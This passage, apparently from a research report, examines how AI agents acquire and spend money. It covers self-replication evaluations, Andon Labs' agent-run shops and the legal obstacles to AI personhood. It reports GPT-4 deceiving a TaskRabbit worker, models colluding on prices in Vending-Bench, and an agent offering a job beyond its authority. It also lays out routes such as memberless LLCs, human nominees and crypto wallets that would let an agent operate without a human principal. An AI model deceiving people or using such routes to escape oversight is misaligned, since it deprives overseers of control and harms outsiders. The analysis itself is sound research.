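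A survey of agent research, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), warns against generalising from the February figures until researchers have repeated the measurement on other platforms and at other times. YeckehZaare's snapshot comes from another date but covers almost entirely the same platform, RentAHuman, which had 980 of the 981 listings that the searches returned. One rival had the remaining listing and another had none.

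It is also unclear how much work gets done. In February only 37 listings (12.2%) had the status "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker hired. By May customers had cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks, although they may have cancelled some because they no longer needed the work. Workers are plentiful, however. The February listings had drawn 50,953 applications, and Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who earned nothing in that time. The site claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening, 776,000 by July and 787,000 profiles by December. An agent that offers fair pay for a simple errand should easily attract applicants, though it may have to choose carefully among them.

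RentAHuman gives a more positive account on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, listing data collection for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. YeckehZaare found that only 48.5% of the tasks required someone to act in the physical world. The rest are jobs such as online research or promotion, some of which a current model could do itself if websites allowed it.

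Identity checks on this market mostly apply to workers. In May, customers asked workers to prove who they were in 30.9% of tasks and asked for a photo in 37.1%, while workers had no dependable way to learn whether a customer was a person, an agent or a script. The usual human safeguard is that workers can refuse a job that looks wrong. This safeguard is weaker when a worker sees only one harmless-looking piece of a larger plan, and it fails when the plan is plainly bad but the worker wants the money. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple content rules that flagged 52 of the 303 listings as likely abuse, such as fraud or impersonation, with one false alarm. The site had no such screening at the time.

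### Dividing $1,000

Suppose a principal gives an agent $1,000 and the agent spends $250 on each kind of purchase. The table uses the prices above and assumes 10 cents for a data lookup and $5 for a thousand advertising views. It leaves out taxes and platform fees.

| Purchase | What $250 obtains | Delivery | Where a person or an identity check comes in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | Ten million input tokens and one million output tokens from Fable 5.2 ($120), and nearly 30 hours on one H100 ($130) | Seconds to minutes | Someone opens the accounts. Nobody reviews each use. |
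| Online services | A domain for a year (about $11), 100 short video clips ($40) and nearly 2,000 data lookups | Seconds | The user confirms the domain. The data needs an account or a funded wallet. |
| Advertising | About 50,000 views | Up to a day for review, longer with verification | The platform may verify the advertiser's legal identity. |
| Human work | Ten tasks at $25 each | Hours to days, if the worker delivers | A worker reads each task and can refuse it. |

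These modest, mostly routine purchases add up to a small public campaign. A million output tokens is about 750,000 words, far more than a website needs. Within a few days, the agent could publish text and video on its own domain, advertise the site to tens of thousands of people and pay people to hand out leaflets in ten towns.

The agent could instead spend the whole $250 computing share on a cluster. At Runpod's cluster price of $4.79 per GPU per hour, that would rent 64 H100s for about 49 minutes. The same $250 would rent the cheapest card for 38 days.

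Nearly every check in the last column happens when someone opens an account. If the principal already has accounts with all the sellers and has connected the agent to them, the only checks left are the user's confirmation of the domain, the review of the ad and the workers' own judgement. An agent that starts with only a card number would face every check.

### Can an agent get money and accounts by itself?

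Evaluators have been testing what AI models can do with money since before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, describes tests by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR. The testers wanted to know whether GPT-4, with a small amount of money and the ability to run code, could make more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to shut down. They concluded from preliminary experiments that the versions they tested were ineffective at this.

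The TaskRabbit episode comes from those tests. Before agreeing to solve the CAPTCHA, the worker half-jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot. The model, which the testers had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA.

The testers suggested that GPT-4 delegate the job to a human worker, although people often retell the episode as a story about an AI that decided to hire one. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who reviewed the testers' record later in 2023, described this suggestion and noted that they also told the model it had credentials for TaskRabbit. GPT-4 had no working browser, so a person carried out its instructions on the website and reported back what appeared. The model came up with the false excuse itself. The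 episode is therefore decent evidence that a model of that time could deceive a stranger in a short conversation, but poor evidence that it could find, hire and pay one.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a much more systematic test in April 2025. Its benchmark, RepliBench, breaks self-replication into obtaining model weights, obtaining money and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. The institute tested five leading models on 20 families of tasks. The models could rent machines from cloud providers but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the families, and on 9 when tested on only the hardest version of each.

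Those scores give the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, which can be high even when a single attempt usually fails. If the attempts are independent and a model succeeds with probability *p* each time, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which passes 50% once *p* is about 7%. Allowing ten attempts is reasonable for writing a program, where failures do little harm, but too generous for opening an account, since a company that has rejected nine suspicious applications may well block the tenth. A real attempt would also have to get through every stage in a row, and with five stages that each succeed 80% of the time, it would do so only about a third of the time.

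Other results from 2025 point to fast improvement. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that success on its self-replication tests rose from about 5% for 2023 models to 60% for the best 2025 models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4.5 (February 2025) reported a score of 40% on a set of agentic tasks, which an earlier card had described as basic steps needed to acquire resources. The company's research agent, deep research, had scored 78% on these tasks. Models on sale in late 2026 are considerably stronger, so the 2025 scores are best read as a minimum for their skill. The scores are less informative about whether agents can pass the identity checks, which also depends on documents and legal status.

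Listings on RentAHuman offer some suggestive evidence from outside the laboratory. Among those from February, Mehta and Deshkumar found an account named after a coding assistant that was posting parts of a larger job, and another agent account requesting an urgent delivery. The timing and wording looked automated, but the researchers could not rule out a person behind either account.

RepliBench tested models partly on sign-up procedures that companies had built for human customers, but some sellers now ask for less. AWS accepts an email address and a card for some software, and Cloudflare's scheme requires no sign-up. For purchases like these, the seller doesn't check the agent's identity and relies on the firm that provided the card or wallet to know its customer.

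## What happened when agents were given real budgets

RepliBench tested models on separate steps, such as renting a server or passing an identity check. Running a business combines many such steps, goes on for months and involves suppliers and customers with their own interests. Most of the public evidence on how agents handle this comes from one San Francisco start-up, Andon Labs, which has put AI agents in charge of vending machines, a shop and a café.

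According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Andon Labs mainly tests models for AI companies before release, and it also has vending machines in the offices of OpenAI and xAI. The company therefore benefits from attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing. But funny failures attract as much attention as successes, and the company has publicised many of its agents' blunders itself.

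### Project Vend

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could hire Andon Labs' staff by the hour to restock the shop.

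Claudius could not buy anything directly from an outside seller. Its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without telling Claudius. A cooperative human therefore made every purchase on its behalf, so this phase shows what an agent chose to do with money but gives very little evidence about whether sellers would have refused to deal with it.

The shop lost money. When a customer offered Claudius $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others asked for them too, and Claudius sold the cubes for less than it had paid. It gave discount codes to almost anyone who argued for one. Someone pointed out that 99% of its customers were Anthropic employees, who all got an employee discount. Claudius then announced that it would end discount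 codes, but it was offering them again within days. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

Claudius's strangest mistakes came on 31 March, when it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next morning, when it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. But it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products when asked for a brand of chocolate milk, and it refused orders for sensitive items. Anthropic concluded that better instructions, tools and models could fix most of the failures, and blamed the discounts partly on Claude's training as a helpful assistant. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly.

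Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes a later phase in which the shop did better. Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5 ran it, and it grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. By December, the shop rarely had a losing week. Claudius still could not make payments, because Anthropic wanted it to check with a human before every purchase.

The newer models were one of several changes. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before placing an order. It also had to look up the cost and delivery time before quoting either to a customer, a simple procedure that Anthropic counted among the most effective changes. Customers had also begun to tire of haggling. Nobody tested these changes separately, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the newer models.

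Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which probably didn't help. Cash was built on the same underlying model and shared many of Claudius's weaknesses. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

People had to intervene in some of both agents' decisions. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree in advance on a price for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January, until an employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures trading. After someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer, although it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage.

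### The newsroom machine

Anthropic's staff grew used to Claudius and tested it less, so Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom and invited reporters to try the setups from both phases. The agent was supposed to order stock, set prices and make a profit, but reporters quickly manipulated it (Retail Customer Experience, *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco*, 2026). They talked it into giving away its entire inventory, and the business went bankrupt (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

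Adding Cash as a manager did not stop the reporters. They used AI to write an official-looking document in which the company's board suspended Cash's approval powers and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed it to Cash, who eventually accepted it, and everything was free again.

The reporters decided where the goods went without having the agent's money or credentials. In practice, anyone who could persuade the agent could use whatever it had access to. The reporters were trying to break the machine, so the bankruptcy is a poor guide to losses in an ordinary office and better evidence of what happens when people try to exploit an agent.

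A later test went somewhat better. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried to mislead Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the event. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead and refused to buy firearms. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything the night before. The supplies arrived just in time. One rejected letter is weak evidence of better resistance to fraud. The confusion came from too many simultaneous requests, which any busy shop will also get.

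### Andon Market

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood, managed by an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company signed a three-year lease, which Luna could not have done itself. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI store manager fired its first human* that Luna received a $100,000 budget, a company card, internet access and instructions to set up a shop and run it profitably. Unlike Claudius, Luna could pay sellers itself.

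Luna designed the brand, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and chose the stock, which includes books, candles, prints and games. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, it advertised for staff and interviewed applicants by phone. It selected two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs. When a reporter visited for Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), the workers were greeting customers and restocking shelves while Luna handled suppliers and prices. The reporter thought the store looked like any other boutique with mediocre home decor.

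*On Running a Real Business*, a blog post by Luna published 13 days after the opening, lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and changes to the staff schedule, that no human approved beforehand. It also describes asking a human "Board" for help when a checkout tool broke. A model's description of its own independence is weak evidence, especially in a post replying to sceptics. The card and the bank account are better evidence that Luna could spend without asking first.

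Luna acted less independently in the August dismissal of a worker than the headlines suggested. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it, and had only issued warnings and arranged extra training. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

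By then the shop had made sales but no profit. A reporter for the local news site SFGATE who visited in September found no customers and a business losing money quickly.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April 2026 and put an agent called Mona in charge. Mona runs on Google's Gemini and started with $21,000, according to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026). Mona arranged electricity and internet access, advertised for baristas on LinkedIn and opened accounts with bakery wholesalers. Human baristas made the coffee and received their instructions on Slack. The café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

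By 12 May, the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink, and the AI agent Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its budget. Mona ordered too much bread on some days and none on others, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 120 eggs for the café, which had no stove, 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes to replace fresh ones, 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. The baristas displayed some of the purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon Labs, suspected that earlier orders had dropped out of Mona's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, so Mona could no longer take them into account.

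Landymore attributes the rapid spending to needless supplies, while the café's operators hoped it reflected one-off setup costs. The operators' explanation is more plausible for most of the money, because napkins and gloves are cheap, but it does not explain the café's poor results in the following months. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that in November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days Mona's token costs equalled or exceeded revenue. The café's main problem is a lack of customers, since a human manager's wages would almost certainly exceed the revenue from ten sales too.

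Mona, the AI running Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, took up the time of people outside the business. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' own account. Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, Sweden's usual electronic identification. It attached a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the application back. When Mona made a mistake with an order, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY". Simon Willison, a software developer, considers it unethical to take up the time of people who never agreed to an experiment and wants a human to approve any action that affects outsiders. The café's accounts do not show the time these people lost, and a limit on Mona's spending would not have prevented the loss.

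### The simulated vending machine

Testing agents in real businesses is slow and expensive, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation called *Vending-Bench 2*. A model manages a vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500 and paying $2 a day for the site. It looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and moves stock with software tools. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

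In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn roughly $63,000, about four times GPT-6 Astra's score, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month, and at that rate models would need almost five more years to match the human estimate. This projection is cautious, since GPT-6 Astra's lead over Opus 5 alone equals more than five months of growth at that rate.

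The simulation leaves out much of what troubled the real businesses. It has no landlord, employees or permits, and nobody asks the agent to prove its identity. Sales depend on the price, weather, season and day of the week, so a sensible price brings customers, whereas Luna and Mona have had to persuade people to come. A model also gets five fresh attempts at the same year, and its mistakes don't waste real suppliers' time.

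A high balance does not show that a model behaved acceptably, either. In a competitive version, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. They began coordinating prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Real shops that agreed on prices would be breaking competition law, but here the proceeds still count toward a score based on the bank balance.

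### What the losses say about money and power

| Business | Model | Money and period | Human help | Financial result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project Vend, first phase | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | About a month in spring 2025 | Andon Labs supplied all goods and labour | Loss |
| Project Vend, later phase | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Later in 2025 | People checked every purchase and undid some decisions | Loss-making weeks largely gone |
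| Newsroom machine | The Claudius setups from both phases | Late 2025 | Reporters were the customers and tried to trick it | Bankrupt |
| Andon Market | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $100,000, from April 2026 | Andon Labs signed the lease and employs the staff | No profit by August |
| Stockholm café | Google Gemini | $21,000, from April 2026 | Baristas made and served everything | No profit by November |

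The argument that a payment account gives an agent general reach assumes that sellers will deal with the agent and that purchases can make up for what it cannot do itself. Andon Market and the café support both assumptions for ordinary goods and services. Luna cannot paint a wall or greet a customer, but the shop has a mural and two people at the counter. Wholesalers opened accounts for Mona. However, a registered company acted as tenant, employer and customer for each agent. These cases therefore show what an agent can do with money and a cooperative company. Without the company, the agents would presumably have achieved much less.

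An agent can lose money and still have the power to change its surroundings, as Luna did from the day the shop opened. Making a profit is harder than making a purchase, because the agent must also persuade people to pay more for the goods than it did. Many plans require only the purchase, and Mona's order of 3,000 rubber gloves would have been a complete success if the task had been to obtain them.

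Losses do limit how long an agent keeps this power. Andon Market has a three-year lease, and $100,000 spread over that term is about $2,800 a month, less than one full-time worker earns at San Francisco's minimum wage. An agent that breaks even can keep its premises and staff indefinitely, but one that loses money will lose them when the budget runs out unless the principal adds more.

Even so, the agents wasted much of what they had, and there are two explanations. One is that money gives little power without judgement. The newsroom machine is the best example, since its stock ended up serving the reporters' purposes. If so, a bigger budget would mostly have led to bigger mistakes, because the agents would have had more to give away and more orders to forget. The other is that these models were bad at running shops. They forgot orders and gave in to customers who haggled, which is ruinous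 for a shop but may matter much less for an agent renting a server or commissioning a leaflet.

The explanations imply different results for stronger models. If the models lacked general judgement, better ones should improve first on narrow, repetitive work and still need rescuing in businesses with employees, regulators and manipulative customers. They would also do much better in simulations than in real businesses. If the models were only weak at shopkeeping, a newer model that remembers more and resists haggling better should make a profit in the same shop with the same human help, and even the older models should have done reasonably well with the same money in other fields.

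The evidence so far is mixed. Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg in June 2026 that humans probably could not run the office vending machine much better than AI now does, but that the shop and the café were messier. Andon Labs has an interest in the first claim, but the second is more credible because it counts against the company. This pattern fits the explanation about general judgement, as does a November test by the research group Epoch AI, which tried six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including those two, met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

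However, neither Luna nor Mona started with a particularly strong model. The ten best models on Vending-Bench 2 in September included no Gemini or Claude Sonnet models. Neither business had a human-run counterpart, and many human owners also lose money in the first year of a boutique or café. Luna and Mona each have only one location and one business idea, so a persistent loss may reflect the location or the idea rather than the agent.

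A fairer test would replace the model behind Luna with the strongest one available and leave the shop, the budget and the human help unchanged. If the shop then made a profit, Luna's poor management would be the better explanation for the earlier losses. If it still lost money, a human manager would have to try running the same shop before anyone could blame the agent's judgement.

Both explanations imply that a stronger model would get more out of the same card. A principal who has watched an agent waste $1,000 on tungsten cubes or canned tomatoes may conclude that the budget is too small to be dangerous. If the principal later switches to a better model, perhaps by changing one line in a settings file, the agent would be able to do more with that budget, even though the card, the limit and the issuer's checks had stayed the same.

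## What money cannot buy for software without legal identity

A stronger model might do more with Luna's company card, but it could not have signed the lease on the shop, because a landlord needs a tenant whom a court can order to pay the rent.

Some things, such as votes, public office and most trust, are not for sale to anyone, human or AI. Other things are sold only to legal persons, meaning human beings and organisations, such as companies, that can own property, owe money and appear in court. Some services, such as bank accounts, are available only to customers who prove their identity, and some work is legal only for people with a licence.

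Money can still influence what it can't buy. An advertiser isn't allowed to buy votes but can spend money to persuade voters, within the limits of election law. The two identity obstacles differ from the others because another person can often get past them on the agent's behalf.

### Contracts that software makes but does not join

American law dealt with software's lack of legal personhood in ordinary purchases long before AI agents could shop. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA) is a 1999 model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that nearly every state has adopted. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds, at least partly, without an individual reviewing what it does. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or read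 the terms, and a program can also form a contract with a person.

When the propane agent orders from a supplier's website, the contract is between the household and the supplier, and the agent is not a party. The "persons" to which the law applies, listed in Section 2, include individuals, corporations and other legal or commercial entities, but not software. The official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool, and the user of a tool is generally responsible for its results. According to the comments, the intention that a contract requires from both parties comes from how the machine is programmed and used.

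The drafters foresaw that this reasoning might become harder to defend. In their comments, they accept that AI could one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they leave courts to interpret the definition accordingly. Today's agents arguably fit that description, but courts will probably keep treating them as tools for most purchases, since otherwise the seller might have nobody to collect from.

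The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (U.S. Code, 2011) similarly says that a contract cannot be denied legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". An agent that acts for nobody does not meet this condition.

Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) also holds users to contracts that their electronic agents make, whether or not they reviewed the terms. But anyone dealing with an electronic agent is not bound by the terms unless a human representative could have reviewed them before the contract was formed. If two agents settle new terms in half a second, the contract could be valid under UETA, but in Uganda either side might be able to avoid it.

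Some lawyers prefer to compare AI agents with human representatives. Bloomberg Government's *OpenClaw Raises Questions on AI Agents Acting as Trustees* argues that agents running on OpenClaw, software that activates them on a timer to pursue their user's goals, fit the centuries-old law of agency. The user delegates a goal, the agent chooses the method, and the user is responsible for the consequences. The user pays under either comparison, but a human representative who exceeds their authority may also have to pay personally, which software can't do. How far the user is bound in that situation is a separate question.

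### Leases, jobs, property, insurance, licences and courts

An agent can negotiate a lease, but someone else must be the tenant. Someone else must also be the employer, who owes wages, withholds tax and is liable for unlawful treatment. Lichtenberg reports that Andon Labs employs the two workers at Andon Market and guarantees their pay. When the shop opened, the company promised that nobody's livelihood would depend "on an AI's judgment alone".

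Title to property needs an owner that can legally hold it. Some property documents also need a notary. UETA's comments describe a notary who must be in the room with a buyer to check the buyer's identity, even if the buyer then emails the signed agreement. Many states now allow notarization by video, but the notary still has to identify a human being.

An agent can buy insurance online for its principal, since the E-SIGN Act expressly covers the insurance business. The principal needs the cover, not the agent, because software that owns nothing and cannot owe damages has no loss to insure.

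Professional licences generally go to named people who have passed exams, or to firms that employ such people. A lawyer or electrician who works for an agent could lose their licence over the job, which gives them a reason to refuse suspicious work. An anonymous worker on RentAHuman lacks that reason.

An agent cannot sue in its own name, either. If a seller takes its money and delivers nothing, the principal has to bring the claim. Forming a company helps only partly, because a company in US federal court must appear through a licensed lawyer. This obstacle makes the others worse, since nobody can enforce a promise made to an agent that has no principal.

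### What a bank has to know

eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks* requires a US bank to obtain a customer's name, address and identification number before opening an account, plus a date of birth for individuals. Americans supply a taxpayer number, and foreigners can use a passport number. The bank must also compare the customer's name with government lists of suspected terrorists and verify the customer's identity within a reasonable time, for example by examining an individual's driving licence or a company's certified articles of incorporation.

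A company doesn't need a date of birth or passport, which software lacks, but it does need a taxpayer number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). According to the IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees*, the application must name a "responsible party" who controls the organisation and its funds. This must be a human being unless the applicant is a government body, and a nominee with little or no control over the assets does not qualify. Under IRS guidance on the online form, applicants must also supply the responsible party's own Social Security or individual taxpayer number.

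These requirements connect an account to a human mainly when it is opened. The identification rule requires the bank to identify the customer, but not to find out who or what writes each later payment instruction. Even when a company opens an account, the rule requires information about the individuals who control the account only in some cases where the bank cannot verify the company by other means, although other rules and the bank's own policies may require more. Once the account is open, the company can connect an agent to it.

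### Laws against AI persons, and a plan for AI companies

Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI, starting with Idaho in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), an article in the *Wake Forest Law Review*, reports that the Idaho bill's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Under the Idaho law, AI, animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho".

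North Dakota and Utah followed. In June 2026, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* counted at least nine states with laws or bills denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. Oklahoma's House had passed one of the bills by 94 votes to 2. The count listed Tennessee's bill as pending, but AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* includes Tennessee among four states that have enacted bans.

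In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (March 2025), a federal appeals court held that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright, partly because the Copyright Act assumes that an author can own property.

None of this changes much for an agent that shops for a principal, because UETA never treated the agent as a person. Bans on AI systems holding corporate office could matter more. Missouri's proposed *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* would stop an AI system from being an officer, director or manager of any legal entity. Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood. A human could still hold the title and approve whatever the agent recommends.

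Delaware is considering the opposite approach. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage day to day. The company could own property, take on debts, sue and be sued. Its single member, a person or another entity, would have to keep it adequately funded. Beyond that, the member would owe the company's debts only after using it for fraud or a wilful violation of law.

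A committee would decide which companies to admit to a supervised trial. Each company would log its activities and identify itself to everyone it dealt with as a test entity without the state's endorsement. Officials could suspend a company or ask a court to dissolve it. The plan excludes banking and expires after 30 months.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal form gives people harmed by an agent something to sue, and that without one the activity will move offshore. Both have a stake in Delaware's plan. Patibanda-Sanchez is the official who would run the programme, and Nay's company, Norm Ai, sells compliance software and is building the framework, according to The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity*. On 26 October, James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked the governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress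 is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). In mid-November, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) still described the plan as a proposed law.

### A company with no members

The law professor Shawn Bayern thinks existing law already goes further than Delaware's plan. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, accepts that a hundred lawyers would probably all deny that a robot can buy real estate, then explains how one could do so in practice through a limited liability company (LLC). An LLC's owners are its members, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets most of its internal rules. The method has four steps:

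1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to act as a software system determines.
3. The founder transfers the system's hardware, and any intellectual property rights that restrict its use, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The company is the legal person and owns the house. The software has no rights of its own, but nobody inside the company can overrule it. The software need not be intelligent, and Bayern suggests that a simple program for brokering cloud computing would be enough.

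Most of the dispute is about step 4. Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, points to statutes such as New York's, which defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". On this reading, the company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves, and courts would reject any other result as absurd.

Bayern replies that a definition does not override a statute's working rules, some of which provide for LLCs without members. Virginia lets people form an LLC without members and sets no default deadline for adding one. Under the uniform act on which many states base their laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even after dissolution, the company can hold property and sue during a winding-up period that can last for years.

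Bayern's reading of the definitions is more convincing. But legislatures allowed memberless LLCs largely so that lawyers could keep ready-made companies for future clients, and Bayern concedes that these differ from a company that software runs indefinitely. A judge could reasonably limit the rules to their original purpose.

If an LLC must have members, Bayern has alternatives. The founder can create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Or the founder can recruit 1,000 scattered members, require 990 of them to approve any change, and pay 20 to promise that they will always vote no. In a post on the University of Oxford's law blog, Bayern (2019) asks whether a company without members really differs from one with thousands who can act only unanimously. One state that permits these arrangements might be enough, because American courts generally apply the law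 of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs.

The law professor Lynn LoPucki has written that human survival may depend on rejecting the premises of this argument. Bayern leaves the policy question to legislatures and notes that the state could still regulate, sue or dissolve such a company. But someone would have to notice the company first, and operating agreements are usually private. Bayern also points out that a promoter could give a false name for a member.

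Bayern's argument is about company law, but a company also needs a taxpayer number to open a bank account. If nobody controls the funds, nobody can truthfully be the responsible party on the application for that number. The founder could obtain it before leaving, but the IRS requires notice of a new responsible party within 60 days, and the company would have no human to name. A memberless LLC might therefore struggle to open a bank account without giving false information, even if it could own a house.

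### Has anyone done it?

No publicly documented company appears to have completed all four steps. The closest claim comes from ClawBank, a project that provides financial services for AI agents. According to JBizNews, ClawBank announced on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed a company, Aineko LLC, in Ohio and obtained a taxpayer number without direct instruction. Da Costa, in *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, repeats the claim that Manfred was the first agent to do this.

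Neither account identifies the LLC's members. Given the IRS rules, the tax application presumably included a human's name and taxpayer number. If so, Manfred did the paperwork a founder would do, which is impressive, but it did not create a company without humans.

Companies now sell help with similar paperwork. Meow's *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* advertises a service in which an agent guides a person through forming a company, opening a bank account and getting a card in one conversation, though the person remains the founder. Crawford (2026), in *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, writes on the same firm's website that forming a company now takes fifteen minutes. Putting an AI inside the ownership structure would test Bayern's idea more directly. According to Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a legal clinic has explored this for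 Wyoming, considering whether an AI could be the managing member of an organisation that coordinates through a blockchain.

### A willing nominee

A much simpler solution is to use a cooperative human as a nominee. A nominee with ordinary identity documents can rent a flat, hire a cleaner and buy insurance, and each seller treats them as a normal customer. The nominee is legally the customer, so they owe the rent. They may also be committing a crime if they lie to a bank about who will control an account.

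If the agent works for a person or company, that person or company can sue a nominee who keeps the money. An agent that acts for nobody has no such protection. If it pays a nominee $100 a month to hold $5,000, the nominee would need 50 months of fees to earn what they could take today.

The agent could instead divide the money among ten nominees, so that each could steal only $500, or five months' fees. But it would pay $1,000 a month in fees, which would use up the whole $5,000 in five months. Lack of legal identity makes it expensive for an agent on its own to keep savings, but matters less if the agent spends its money quickly.

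### A wallet with no name on it

An agent can avoid the bank by keeping its money in a crypto wallet. Kennedy, in *When AI agents start making payments*, quotes Brian Armstrong, the founder of the crypto exchange Coinbase, as saying that agents "can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet". "Control" would be more accurate than "own", but a program can generate the key to a wallet without showing anyone identification. Bayern (2014) had already argued, in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, that Bitcoin lets software do business on its own account, with no financial tie to an existing person.

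An agent that earns $1,000 in stablecoins by selling its work can spend them with any seller that accepts them and does not ask for identification. If the propane supplier accepts only dollars, somebody has to convert the tokens. American exchanges that do this for customers must run anti-money-laundering programmes and normally ask for identification, and the dollars must then go into a bank account, so the agent again needs a nominee. Transfers on most large blockchains are also public, so investigators who identify the nominee at the exchange can often trace the tokens back through earlier payments.

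An agent that both earns and spends stablecoins doesn't face this check. The check therefore matters less as more sellers accept stablecoins, unless governments adopt proposals to register agents' wallets directly. Rent, wages and most shopping still require ordinary money.

### Someone to hold responsible

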